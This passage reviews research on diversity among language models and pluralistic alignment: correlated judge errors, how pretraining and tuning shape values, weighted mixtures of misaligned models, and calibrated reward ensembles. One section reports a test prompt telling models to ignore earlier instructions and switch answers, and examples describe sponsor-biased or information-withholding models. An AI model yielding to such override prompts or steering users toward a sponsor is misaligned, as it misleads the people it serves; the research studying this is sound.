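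Even the more varied groups of models shared many flaws. When Eisenstein and colleagues used one group to train a chatbot, about half of its answers became lists, although only about 8% of the answers people had preferred were lists. Summaries doubled in length. Training for factual accuracy led to short summaries with few numbers. All the models in a group scored outputs with these habits higher, so averaging their scores couldn't remove the habits. The models shared both their preference data and their source of pretraining text, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two caused the flaws.

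These T5 models are tiny by current standards, and a new seed is the smallest possible change to pretraining. Earlier work on image recognition suggests that new data matters more. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) compared 82 models. Two models' errors differed least when only the seed changed, and differed more with new training settings, then a new architecture, a new training objective and finally a new dataset. Combining a standard model with 76.5% accuracy and a very differently trained one with 75.5% gave 83.4% accuracy. However, the pairs with the most different errors usually differed in both objective and dataset, so it is hard to attribute the effect to the data alone.

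The choice of base model also affects a language model's values. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten leading reward models score single words as answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, while those built on Google's Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about love and relationships. The pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma already differed in the same way.

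The researchers then trained their own reward models on Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. With 77,000 human preferences, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. With a different dataset, about 100,000 preferences removed most of the gap, but models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after that much training. So pretraining by different companies can leave a difference in values that the same later training doesn't erase. However, preferring "freedom" to "love" in one-word answers is quite different from having a viewpoint on an actual dilemma.

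### Judges from one base and from many companies

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, trained two language models to judge which of two answers is better. They started from the same Qwen model and used the same method for both judges, changing only the training seed. The judges' errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, depending on prompt style, compared with a mean of 0.24 between different models. The second judge added just 0.11 effective votes to the panel.

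These figures aren't directly comparable with the illustration, because right-or-wrong results correlate less strongly than the scores that determine them. If each judge errs whenever a normally distributed score falls below its average, a correlation of 0.67 between the judges' scores gives a correlation of 0.46 between their errors.

Judges can be just as similar without a common base. Hossain and colleagues also tested six leading models (three versions of Gemini, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) and five smaller open ones on 400 pairs of answers:

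| Pair of judges | Mean error correlation |
|---|---|
| Two leading models from the same company | 0.40 |
| Two leading models from different companies | 0.42 |
| Two open models | 0.20 |
| One leading and one open model | 0.07 |

Kim and colleagues also found that a shared developer matters less than high accuracy. Some of the contrast in the table is arithmetic, because a judge that is wrong 10% of the time and one that is wrong 34% of the time can't have an error correlation above 0.46. Some of it reflects items that are hard for all leading models. Adjusting for these lowered the average correlation between leading models from about 0.47 to 0.28, so much of the correlation remained.

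Different models' errors may be correlated because companies tune the models in similar ways. In a small test of this idea, the researchers gave three open models the same kind of preference training, and the average error correlation fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. But the training used only about 200 examples, and the direction of the change depended on which models they included, so the test provides little evidence about training at the scale of a large company.

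Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, covered a wider range of developers, collecting answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models by 20 providers. They measured how far apart the answers were in meaning, on a scale where 0 means identical. The average distance for the 703 pairs of models ranged only from 0.16 to 0.39. Some closeness is inevitable when models answer the same prompts, as with the similarity scores that Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined, and the study had no human answers for comparison.

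Some differences within this narrow range were useful. Tieman and Markou measured how much structure two models' answers shared by testing how well a compression program could shorten them together, after adjusting for length and mix of characters. Models whose answers shared less structure also gave fewer of the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. Panels of five models chosen for low overlap in structure gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally accurate panels. Tieman and Markou's intuition, which they didn't test, is that the range is narrow because developers use similar data, architectures and methods, and perhaps train on outputs from each other's models.

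### Does later training reduce variety?

*The Alignment Tax* (2026) attributes the loss of variety in a model's answers to later training. It compares the base version of Qwen3-14B with the version tuned to follow instructions. Each version answered 200 questions ten times each. After similar answers were grouped, the base model averaged 9.26 distinct answers per question and the tuned model 3.58. The tuned model gave essentially one answer to 28.5% of the questions, compared with 1% for the base model.

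The grouping relied on shared word pairs, so two answers with the same content but different wording could count as distinct. Some of the base model's variety may therefore be only in phrasing. The experiment also measured how much one model's answers vary, whereas a panel depends on how much models differ from each other.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, conclude nearly the opposite, that models probably learn in pretraining to converge on one answer and that later training acts as a catalyst. In their experiments, fine-tuning data could reveal and amplify this tendency but couldn't create it. Prompting alone also made base models converge like tuned ones.

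Both accounts can be right if pretraining determines which answer a model favours and later training makes it choose that answer more often. Suppose a base model gives answers A, B and C with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and tuning sharpens these by cubing each one and rescaling them to add up to 100%. They become 78%, 17% and 5%. The effect on agreement between two models depends on whether they started with the same favourite:

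| | Chance of the same answer before tuning | Chance after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Both models favour A | 38% | 64% |
| One favours A and the other favours B | 34% | 27% |

In the second row, the other model starts with 30% for A, 50% for B and 20% for C. The same sharpening makes models more alike if they have the same most likely option, and less alike if they don't. In both cases, each model becomes less varied.

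Sharpening also hurts most where people disagree. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well models predict the spread of human answers, shows that instruction tuning improves predictions on questions where most people agree and worsens them where opinion is divided. The benefit disappears at a normalised entropy of about 0.8 (0 is unanimity and 1 is an even split), which on a yes-or-no question means a split of about 76% to 24%. A panel of base models might therefore retain minority answers that their tuned versions rarely give, though base models are harder to use because they don't reliably follow instructions.

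### When models acquire their values

The choice of training data can also change which position a model takes, so sharpening doesn't explain all the effects of tuning. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the positions of Llama and Qwen models on eleven topics during later training. The first stage was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The datasets included WildChat, which consists of real conversations with GPT-3.5, and Alpaca, which contains instructions and answers that a language model generated.

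The two datasets, neither of which was mainly meant to teach values, shifted the same base model's answers in different directions. On immigration, a small Llama model's probability of a neutral answer rose by 0.38 after training on WildChat. After training on Alpaca, that probability barely changed, but the probability of a supportive answer rose by 0.15. These shifts matched the training data, in which about 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive.

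The next stage, preference optimisation, trains a model to favour the better answer in each pair. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that with standard datasets this changes a model's values little, because the two answers usually differ in style but express much the same position. That conclusion seems too strong for some topics, such as climate change, where two of the three training methods raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.20 and 0.27. When the researchers built pairs with opposing positions, the results depended on the method. On immigration, when the preferred answers were supportive, the DPO method raised support by 0.53, while the PPO method left it unchanged.

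The study began with finished base models, so it can't show how much pretraining shapes a model's values. But it shows that models tuned from the same base can take different positions on topics like immigration.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) show this more strongly in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They used American survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers. They mixed the two groups' answers in eleven proportions, from 0% to 100%, and fine-tuned a copy of the same Llama model on each mixture. Among answers that matched either party's majority, the share that matched the Democrats' ranged from 0.00 to 0.99 across the copies. On these questions, tuning overrode whatever the copies had in common, so the illustration's variance of 1 for the tuning part would be far too low.

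The researchers also held back some questions from training. The models' leanings carried over to these questions more weakly, and the leanings stopped growing once one group supplied more than about 70% of the training answers. This qualifies the illustration, which assumes that the tuning part vanishes on untouched subjects. If half of each tuning effect carried over, its variance would be 0.25 and the correlation would be 4/5.25, or 0.76, between the original 0.67 and 0.80. The held-back questions came from the same surveys and concerned the same group differences, so tuning on party politics might have less effect on a more distant subject, such as advice about a friendship.

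Tuning on a mix of groups' answers also exaggerated the majority's share. If 70% of the training answers came from one group, the model gave that group's answer on more than 70% of the questions the training covered. Letting the model reason before answering reduced this effect. The exaggeration is an argument for using separate models, because a single model tuned on everyone's answers will tend to lose the minority's.

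### Do values converge as models grow?

The best-known evidence for convergence comes from *Utility Engineering* (2025), in which 23 models repeatedly chose between pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. The researchers used these choices to calculate each model's utility, or degree of preference, for every outcome. The more capable two models were, the more similar their utilities. The researchers hypothesize that overlapping pretraining data drives this convergence.

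The increase in similarity with size has at least two other possible explanations. First, GPT-4o and the other commercial models had also been through later training, which may have become more uniform among the most capable models. Second, larger models may seem more similar only because they express their preferences more reliably. In the same experiment, smaller models expressed less confident preferences and more often preferred X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. In the illustration, reducing the noise variance from 3 to 1 raises the correlation from 0.50 to 0.67 without any change in the models' underlying values. To rule out this second explanation, the researchers would have to compare the similarity between two models with the similarity between repeated measurements of each one.

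### Learning from other models

Companies often train one model on another's outputs, a practice called distillation. For example, training on WildChat's GPT-3.5 conversations made models more neutral, probably because GPT-3.5 often avoided taking sides.

Values can also spread between models through answers that contain no opinions. Liu and colleagues tuned pairs of Llama models towards opposite groups, then had each model answer 5,000 questions from tests of common sense, general knowledge or school mathematics. They trained smaller "student" models on these answers. Students trained on answers from a model that leaned towards one group agreed with that group more than students trained on the opposite model's answers did. This held on average for each of the three tests, three kinds of group and three student models, including students from the Qwen and OLMo families, though the effect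 was weakest for Qwen.

The teachers had unusually strong leanings, so ordinary distillation may have a smaller effect. Still, distillation can give models from different companies similar values even when their pretraining data is separate. If a developer uses one strong model to write training examples for every member of a panel, some of that model's values may also spread to all of them.

### Telling the explanations apart

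Pretraining, similar tuning and distillation can all produce models that agree, but they lead to different predictions when researchers change one stage at a time:

| Comparison | Mainly pretraining | Mainly similar tuning | Mainly distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned base models from different developers | Already favour the same answers | Favour different answers | Agree only if their pretraining text contains many of the same models' outputs |
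| One base, tuned on different values | Copies still agree | Copies diverge | Copies diverge unless one model wrote all the data |
| Different bases, tuned on the same data | Differences between bases remain | Models become alike | Models also resemble the data's author on unrelated questions |

The evidence is mixed. Fortier and colleagues found that base models converged, while Christian and colleagues found a lasting difference between Llama and Gemma. Bhatia and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both found that copies of the same model diverge on the topics in their tuning data. Tuning on WildChat made Llama and Qwen models similarly neutral, but training reward models with different bases on identical preference data only partly closed the gap between them.

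Pretraining therefore seems to be only part of the reason that models give similar answers. It probably gives models many of the same default answers, especially on matters that nobody tunes deliberately, and later training makes them give those answers more consistently. Tuning data can replace the defaults on topics it covers directly. Distillation may account for some of the similarity between different companies' models, but there is no good estimate of how much.

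A better experiment would combine several bases with several tuning datasets, some produced by people and some by models, and test every combination on questions that divide people. With four bases and four datasets, there would be 16 models, of which 24 pairs would share only a base, 24 would share only tuning data and 72 would share neither. If pairs with the same base agreed much more often than pairs with the same data, pretraining would be the larger influence. Agreement among the other 72 pairs would suggest that all the bases or all the datasets have something in common.

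### When tuning gives a panel a new viewpoint

Two models with a common base are most likely to express different views on a subject if they are tuned on data supporting opposing positions on it. Preference pairs that differ mainly in tone won't make their views differ. The order of training matters too. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a second round of supervised fine-tuning on balanced data removed an earlier leaning, while DPO on the same data left most of it in place.

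A leaning acquired only in the second stage of training may also be fragile. When a prompt instructed models to ignore earlier instructions and choose the opposing group's answer, those tuned towards Republicans in both stages switched answers on 2% of questions, and those tuned towards Democrats in both stages on 14%. Among models that were neutral after the first stage, those tuned towards Republicans in the second switched on 10%, and those tuned towards Democrats on 39%. A panel member that switches this easily may also switch when other members argue against it.

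Even models that differ strongly and stably may all leave out views that many people hold. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans choose option A over option B on some question. Two models, each tuned to one party's majority answer, will both choose A, so B will be missing from the pool although roughly a third of people hold it. Liu and colleagues could not detect this gap with their method, because they kept only questions on which the two majorities differed. Training on the full range of a group's answers could help, if the tuning didn't exaggerate the majority again.

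A developer can check whether the tuning has worked by tuning two models to different communities, and two more to the same community with different random seeds. If the first two disagree on 30% of new questions and the second two on 25%, most of the apparent difference between the communities is chance variation in training. If the figures are 30% and 5%, the tuning has made a real difference, and the developer can then ask members of each community whether their model represents them.

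## Weighted mixtures: when several misaligned models can represent one person

A panel of models can come close to a person's values even if no single model does. If one model puts too much weight on safety and another too little, some mixture of the two may weigh it about as the person does. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, state exactly when such a mixture exists. They also prove that, under strong assumptions, the person can benefit from the mixture without knowing it.

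### The convex hull condition

Let u(a, y) be the person's utility, from 0 to 1, if they take action a when the state of the world is y. Let Uᵢ(a, y) be the utility of model i, or of the company behind it, in the same situation. The models meet the condition with error ε if there are weights w₁ to wₖ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c such that

largest value, over all a and y, of |w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

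The convex hull of the models' utility functions is the set of all their weighted averages. The condition therefore holds when the person's utility is within ε of one of these averages, up to an additive constant. The constant doesn't matter because adding the same amount to every option's utility doesn't change which option is best.

Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults several medical models, each built or sponsored by a drug company. Every model prefers better treatments but also prefers its sponsor's drug. Suppose model A adds 0.2 to the value of drug A, and model B adds 0.2 to the value of drug B:

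| | Doctor | Model A | Model B | Average of the models | Average minus 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1, drug A | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Patient 1, drug B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Patient 2, drug A | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Patient 2, drug B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Model A wrongly favours drug A for patient 2, and model B wrongly favours drug B for patient 1. Their average ranks the drugs correctly for both patients. With equal weights and c = −0.1, it matches the doctor's utility exactly, so ε is 0.

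This works only because each drug is favoured by one of the models. If there were also a drug C that neither model favours, the average would overrate A and B by 0.1 compared with C, and the smallest possible ε would be 0.05.

### Why the user loses at most 2ε

The theorem holds even if nobody calculates the average. In the version with the fewest assumptions, each company commits to how its model will converse. The user tests all the models and uses only the one that serves them best. The companies care what the user does, whichever model the user picks. A drug maker, for example, profits from a prescription even if a rival's model recommended it. The market is in equilibrium when no company can do better by changing only its own model.

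Let V be the user's expected utility in equilibrium and V* what they would get from a single, perfectly aligned model. The proof goes by contradiction:

1. Suppose V is less than V* − 2ε.
2. Any company could make its model converse as a perfectly aligned one would. The user would then choose that model, because V* is more than V, and the outcome would be the same whichever company had made the change.
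3. In equilibrium, no company gains from this change. Each company's expected utility under the aligned model is therefore no higher than it is now.
4. Multiply each company's inequality by its weight and add them up. The weighted sum of the companies' utilities is also no higher under the aligned model than it is now.
5. That weighted sum is always within ε of u − c. It is therefore at least V* − c − ε under the aligned model and at most V − c + ε now. So V* − ε ≤ V + ε, which means V is at least V* − 2ε after all.

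The user's utility is roughly a mixture of the companies' utilities, so anything that would help the user by more than 2ε would also help at least one company, and that company would offer it. In the example with the unsponsored drug C, ε is 0.05, so the doctor loses at most 0.1. Collina and colleagues prove the same bound for a user who talks to all the models before each decision, if one aligned model could lead the user to the best action.

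The result depends on competition, as another example in the paper shows. A judge hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, and the defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. The judge's utility is the sum of the two lawyers' utilities, so the condition holds exactly. But suppose each lawyer ignores the other. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge will convict without further information. The defence lawyer says "innocent" whenever the defendant is innocent and half the time when the defendant is guilty, which is just credible enough for the judge to acquit. The judge then reaches the right verdict two times in three, no more often than by convicting everyone without hearing either lawyer.

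The theorem makes the demanding assumptions that companies reach an equilibrium of a game, even though that equilibrium is hard to compute, and that the user judges every model correctly. In simulated markets of up to six models, the user never did worse than the bound allows, and adding a second model usually helped a good deal, but those markets had only a few possible states and actions. When one developer assembles a panel, there is no such competition, so the developer has to find the weights.

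### Who lies outside the hull

There is a second reason why a person might lie near the hull. Suppose developers all try to match the person's utility and miss at random, so that each model is right on average and the errors are independent. A plain average of k models then meets the condition with probability at least 1 − δ if

k > ln(2N/δ) / (2ε²)

where N is the number of combinations of an action and a state. With N = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this requires 415 models. That many may not be necessary, since the bound covers the worst case, but no number is enough if the models share a bias.

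A small example with two yes-or-no questions shows the effect of a shared bias. We describe each model by two numbers, its utility for "yes" on each question. Its utility for "no" is 1 minus that number. Four models sit at the corners of a square, at (0.6, 0.6), (0.6, 0.9), (0.9, 0.6) and (0.9, 0.9), so all lean towards "yes" on both questions. A person at (0.2, 0.3) leans towards "no" on both.

The closest mixture to this person is the model at (0.6, 0.6), which is √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5 away. Adding more models inside the square doesn't change that distance, because a weighted average of points in the square is also in the square. The constant c doesn't change it either, since it raises "yes" and "no" equally. The theorem's ε is 0.4, the larger of the two gaps, so the guarantee allows a loss of 0.8 on a scale that only runs from 0 to 1.

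Adding a model at (0.1, 0.2) brings the person inside the hull. Weights of 0.80 on the new model, 0.13 on (0.6, 0.6) and 0.07 on (0.6, 0.9) give the person's position, (0.2, 0.3), apart from rounding. Most of the improvement comes from the new model alone, which is 0.14 from the person. But the new model doesn't have to be a close match. If it were at (0, 0) instead, it would be 0.36 from the person, and a mixture of two-thirds of it and one-third of (0.6, 0.9) would give exactly (0.2, 0.3).

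A mixture can therefore use a model that is too extreme for anyone to want on its own. But it needs at least one model on the opposite side of the person's values from the others. Many people may lack such a model now, since the 21 models that Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested matched only 41% of human scores on two value dimensions.

### Experiments with prompts, films and polls

Collina and colleagues tested whether a hull contains a better match than any of its members. For moral judgements, they used 1,000 scenarios from ETHICS, a dataset of short ethical cases. They prompted GPT-4.1 mini to answer as an everyday person with common sense and rate each action from 0 (definitely wrong) to 100 (definitely right). These ratings stood in for the human's. GPT-4.1 then reworded the prompt in 100 ways, and GPT-4.1 mini rated the scenarios again with each version.

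For films, the researchers used MovieLens, a database of ratings by real viewers. The target was each film's average human rating, and the members were 100 versions of a prompt to rate films as a typical viewer would. In both tests, they chose the weights that minimised squared error on four-fifths of the items, then measured the error on the rest.

| Compared with the best single member | ETHICS | MovieLens |
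|---|---|---|
| Squared error, weights adding up to 1 | 52% lower | 71% lower |
| Squared error, any non-negative weights | 52% lower | 75% lower |
| Members with non-zero weight (any non-negative weights) | 18 of 100 | 26 of 100 |

The unweighted average of the members did poorly, and on MovieLens it did worse than the best single member, so the gain came from choosing the weights well rather than from mixing alone.

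Squared error makes the gains look larger than they are. A 75% reduction in squared error halves the typical error, and a 52% reduction lowers it by about 31%. On MovieLens, part of the gain may come from correcting ratings that were too high or too low overall, which a single member with a fitted scale could also do.

The ETHICS result is weak evidence about people, because the "human" and all 100 members are the same model with different prompts. It shows that a mixture can cancel out the effects of wording. Collina and colleagues also tried members with real differences in outlook, including a utilitarian, a legal analyst and a social justice advocate, and the weighted mixtures again clearly beat the best member. But one of the six outlooks, an "everyday intuitionist", sounds much like the target.

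Another limitation is that the experiments report an average error, while the theorem requires the largest error to be small. Suppose a mixture matches a person perfectly on 99 cases and misses by 0.5 on the hundredth. Its average squared error is 0.0025. But even the best constant c leaves an error of 0.25 on every case, so ε is 0.25. The guarantee then allows a loss of 0.5, which is half the scale.

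The polling test used real people's answers to Pew surveys of American opinion. An earlier project had collected answers to the same surveys from nine language models, all from 2023 or before. For each survey, Collina and colleagues sampled 50 respondents and fitted a separate mixture of the models to each one. A respondent's utility was 1 for the option they chose and 0 for the others, and a model's utility for an option was the probability it gave that option. On all four surveys they present in detail, the best non-negative mixture had a lower error than the best single model, and the error generally fell as they added models.

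Some of this improvement may come from hedging. Suppose two models each put all their probability on one of two options, and each picks the respondent's option on 60% of questions. Both are right on 40% of questions, both are wrong on 20%, and they disagree on the other 40%. Each model's average squared error is 0.4. The mixture averages their probabilities, giving each option 0.5 when they disagree, so its error is 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.3. This is a quarter lower, but the mixture ranks the respondent's answer first no more often than either model does alone, because the two options tie wherever the models disagree. Counting how often the mixture's top option matches the respondent's answer would distinguish better representation from hedging.

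### How to find a person's weights

In all these tests, the researchers fitted the weights to the target's own answers. Holding back a fifth of the items guards against overfitting, but the method still needs the target's answers to the other four-fifths, and few people will rate hundreds of scenarios before using a model.

Choices between two answers are easier to collect. Most methods of this kind mix reward functions, which score answers for qualities such as brevity or warmth, and then tune a model to the mixture. Suppose answer X scores 0.9 for brevity and 0.2 for warmth, and answer Y scores 0.4 and 0.8. If w is the weight on brevity, a person who prefers X has

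0.9w + 0.2(1 − w) > 0.4w + 0.8(1 − w)

so w must be above 0.55. Another choice might show that it is below 0.7. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) speeds this up by asking about the pairs that would tell it most about the weights. In its tests with people, some participants preferred the personalised answers almost every time, while others were close to indifferent.

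Estimating the weights takes more data when there are many qualities. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) estimated weights over 29 reward functions from 500 pieces of feedback. For two simulated people, it trained a summarising model with each person's weights and another with equal weights. A judge playing the person preferred the personalised model to the equal-weight one in 98% of decided comparisons for one person and 85% for the other. The judge also almost always preferred that person's model to the other person's. Real people are less consistent than simulated people who follow a fixed description, so they would probably need to give more feedback for the same result.

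*Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) points out that preference data for every user is expensive and noisy, and that preferences change. Asking people to state their weights doesn't solve the problem, because someone who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness may find that a model trained with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 doesn't behave as they intended.

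Their alternative is to train a small portfolio of models in advance, so that for every possible weighting of the rewards at least one model is nearly the best available. A user can then try the models and pick one. The method lays a grid over the possible weightings, trains a new model only where no existing one is known to be good enough, and discards redundant models. In experiments, these portfolios generally came closer to the best scores than portfolios of the same size built from evenly spaced or random weights.

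The guaranteed limit on a portfolio's size is very loose. With d rewards and tolerances μ and α, it is

d × (2 + (6/μ) × ln(1/α))^(d − 1)

For three rewards, μ = 0.1 and α = 0.01, this comes to about 230,000 models. Practical portfolios are far smaller, but the number given by the formula can grow quickly as rewards are added. A portfolio also covers only weightings of the rewards someone chose to include. If none of those rewards measures respect for tradition, for instance, changing the weights can't add it.

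### When there is more than one user

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* models one user, or many users with identical utilities. People with opposed preferences can't share a set of weights. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes how a single reward function fails two such people. If one user prefers a formal answer to a casual one and the other prefers the reverse, the function learns to score both answers about equally, which satisfies neither user.

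A sequel, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), extends the market to many users. Competition protects everyone if companies can offer each user a different model and a version of the hull condition holds for each user separately. A company that sees one user doing badly can improve its offer to that user without changing what others get.

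If each company must offer everyone the same model, the market can fail completely. Suppose two companies know a fact that two users need. Without it, each user will choose a safe but nearly worthless option. Company 1 gains 1/3 if user 1 learns the fact and 2/3 if user 2 chooses the safe option, and company 2 has the same payoffs with the users swapped. Because a shared model that informs one user informs both, a company that reveals the fact gets 1/3 instead of 2/3. Both companies therefore stay silent, although the condition holds exactly. With personal models, company 1 would inform user 1 and company 2 would inform user 2.

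A stricter condition restores the guarantee for public models, at least when a model can reveal all it knows. Each company's utility must be close to a non-negative mixture of the users' utilities, so that no company gains from keeping someone uninformed. Collina and colleagues used the same kind of polling data, with demographic groups as users, and found that mixtures of models approximated the groups' opinions well, though some groups were harder to match. Errors for the stricter condition were about 40% larger. Groups are probably easier to match than individuals, because a group's answers, like a model's probabilities, are spread over several options.

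### Pairwise calibration

Instead of finding weights for each person, a developer can build one set of models whose disagreements mirror those of a population. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), Halpern, Micha and colleagues do this with an ensemble of reward functions, each with a weight. For a pair of answers to the same prompt, let p* be the share of people who prefer the first answer, and p̂ the total weight of the reward functions that score it higher. The ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if

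average of (p̂ − p*)² over prompts and pairs of answers ≤ ε

Here ε is the average squared gap, whereas in the hull condition it is the largest gap. Suppose 70% of people prefer a formal answer to a casual one. Three reward functions with weights 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 match this split exactly if the first two score the formal answer higher and the third scores the casual one higher. A single reward function can only score one of the two answers higher, so its squared gap is at least 0.3² = 0.09.

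Each reward function is then used to tune a separate model. An application can show answers from all the models, let users choose the one that suits them, or pick one at random with probability proportional to its weight.

An ensemble of 1/(4ε) reward functions, rounded up, is always enough to keep the average squared gap at or below ε, however many people and questions there are. If we choose k people at random and give each one's reward function a weight of 1/k, then for any pair of answers, the share of the k who prefer the first has a variance of p*(1 − p*)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). The expected average squared gap over all pairs is therefore at most 1/(4k), so at least one group of k people has a gap that small. Keeping the typical gap to 10 percentage points (ε = 0.01) takes 25 reward functions, and keeping it to 5 points takes 100.

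Low calibration error doesn't guarantee high coverage. If an ensemble leaves out 8% of the population, it is off by at most 8 percentage points on any pair, so its error is at most 0.08² = 0.0064. An ensemble with ε = 0.01 can therefore omit every view that only those people hold.

### What "outlier-free" means

A calibrated ensemble might include a reward function that almost everyone would reject. To rule this out, Halpern and colleagues define a disagreement score, the probability that a reward function and a randomly chosen person prefer different answers in a random pair. They call a reward function an outlier if its score exceeds β times the lowest achievable score plus a margin γ.

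They prove that outliers are never essential. If an ensemble has error ε and γ = (β + 1)√ε for some β of at least 2, then outliers hold at most 1/(β − 1) of the weight, and a pruned ensemble without any of them has an error of at most (√ε + 1/(β − 1))².

But a reward function that faithfully represents a minority can also be an outlier. Suppose 10% of people disagree with the other 90% on half of all pairs, and everyone agrees on the rest. The majority's reward function has a disagreement score of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and the minority's has 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. With β = 5 and ε = 0.0001, the threshold is 5 × 0.05 + 0.06 = 0.31, so pruning removes the minority's function, and with it the minority's view. This raises the error to only 0.005, well within what the theorem permits.

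On very divisive questions the definition has the opposite problem and excludes nobody. In MultiPref, one of Halpern and colleagues' datasets, only 63% of annotators on average chose the majority answer, so the lowest achievable disagreement score is about 0.37. With β = 2 and ε = 0.01, a reward function would need a score above 1.04 to be an outlier, which is impossible because the score is a probability.

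### Building a calibrated ensemble

Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general, so Halpern and colleagues add one reward model at a time. They train the first to predict the share of people who prefer each answer, train each later model on what the ensemble still gets wrong, and readjust all the weights after each addition. They don't need to know who made each judgement, but several people must have judged each pair of answers. Many preference datasets don't meet this requirement because they record only one judgement per pair or only the majority's choice.

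The researchers trained ensembles of up to eight reward models, all based on Llama 3 8B, on four datasets. On prompts kept out of training, ensembles of two to four usually had lower calibration error than the best possible single model. The gains tapered off at around six models.

How impressive this is depends on the dataset. An equal mixture of two reward functions that always contradict each other predicts an even split on every pair of answers, which gives no information. If a share m of people choose the majority answer, the mixture's squared error is (m − 0.5)², while that of the best single reward function is (1 − m)². The difference, (1 − m)² − (m − 0.5)², simplifies to 0.75 − m, so the mixture has a lower average error than any single reward function whenever the average majority share is below 75%.

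| Dataset | Who judged the answers | Average judgements per pair | Average majority share | Does an even split beat the best single reward function? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | People | 4 | 63% | Yes |
| HelpSteer2 | People | 3.5 | 74% | Yes, barely |
| PersonalLLM | Ten reward models | 10 | 76% | No, narrowly |
| Reddit TL;DR | People | 7.6 | 84% | No |

Outperforming a single reward function is easy on MultiPref, so the results on Reddit TL;DR, where people compared summaries of online posts, are the best evidence that the ensembles learned something real about human disagreement.

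The reward models in an ensemble ranked answers differently. On MultiPref, the rank correlations between them ranged from −0.33 to 0.69, where 1 means identical rankings. But their preferred answers differed less. When the question was whether the Bible is based on facts, the top choices of five reward models were all cautious and neutral, and differed mainly in tone, length and emphasis.

Matching the shares also doesn't mean any member's answers match a real person's. Suppose half of a population supports both stricter gun laws and higher taxes, and the other half opposes both. An ensemble could match these figures with one member that answers in favor of stricter gun laws but against higher taxes, and another that answers the reverse. Each policy would have 50% support, but neither member would represent anyone on both issues. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many ensembles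 fit the same shares and that this kind of data can't identify the true one. Records of each person's answers across issues would help.

### Surrounding people or standing for them

A mixture for one person and a set for a population need different members:

| | Mixture for one person | Calibrated set for a population |
|---|---|---|
| What a weight means | How much a member counts for this person | What share of people's choices a member stands for |
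| Useful members | Can be extreme, as long as they surround the person | Should express views that people hold |
| Data needed | Many choices by the same person | Several people's choices on each pair |

On the two yes-or-no questions used earlier, everyone falls within the square formed by four models at (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), so each person has a weighted mixture that matches them exactly. But if most people are near (0.5, 0.5), the four models used separately represent hardly any of them. Two models at (0.2, 0.3) and (0.7, 0.6) represent everyone without mixing if half the population is at each point. However, mixing two models only produces points on the line between them, so a newcomer at (0.3, 0.8) is 0.38 away from the nearest mixture.

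A developer who wants to personalise answers should therefore look for models that differ as much as possible in every direction, and collect enough of each user's choices to find that user's weights. When an answer has to show a whole population's views, the same extreme models could lower validity, because each would represent the views of few people or none.

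## Summarising, routing and pooling models tuned to different communities

One way to build a panel of models that express views people hold is to train each model on one community's writing. *Modular Pluralism* (Feng, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) presented the first main system of this kind. In it, a large model reads comments from six small community models and then writes the final answer. The system covered more values than simpler methods on its original test, but usually fewer on health questions. Much of the loss seems to happen when the large model condenses the comments into one answer.

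### How Modular Pluralism works

All six community models start from the same checkpoint of Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Three of them continue training on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning American news, and the other three on social media posts with the same leanings. Each then writes a comment on the user's question. A main model, such as ChatGPT, uses the comments in one of three ways:

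- To give an Overton answer, it reads all six comments and writes a response with their help.
- To adopt a requested value or identity, it picks the comment that reflects it best and responds on that basis.
- To match a population, it answers a multiple-choice question six times, each time after reading a different comment, and a program averages the six sets of probabilities.

The average can weight each community, for example by its share of the population. Suppose the main model answers "yes" with probability 0.9 after a left-leaning comment, 0.6 after a centrist one and 0.2 after a right-leaning one. Equal weights give an average of 0.57, while weights of 30%, 30% and 40% give 0.53. Feng and colleagues used equal weights, so they didn't test whether population weights improve the match.

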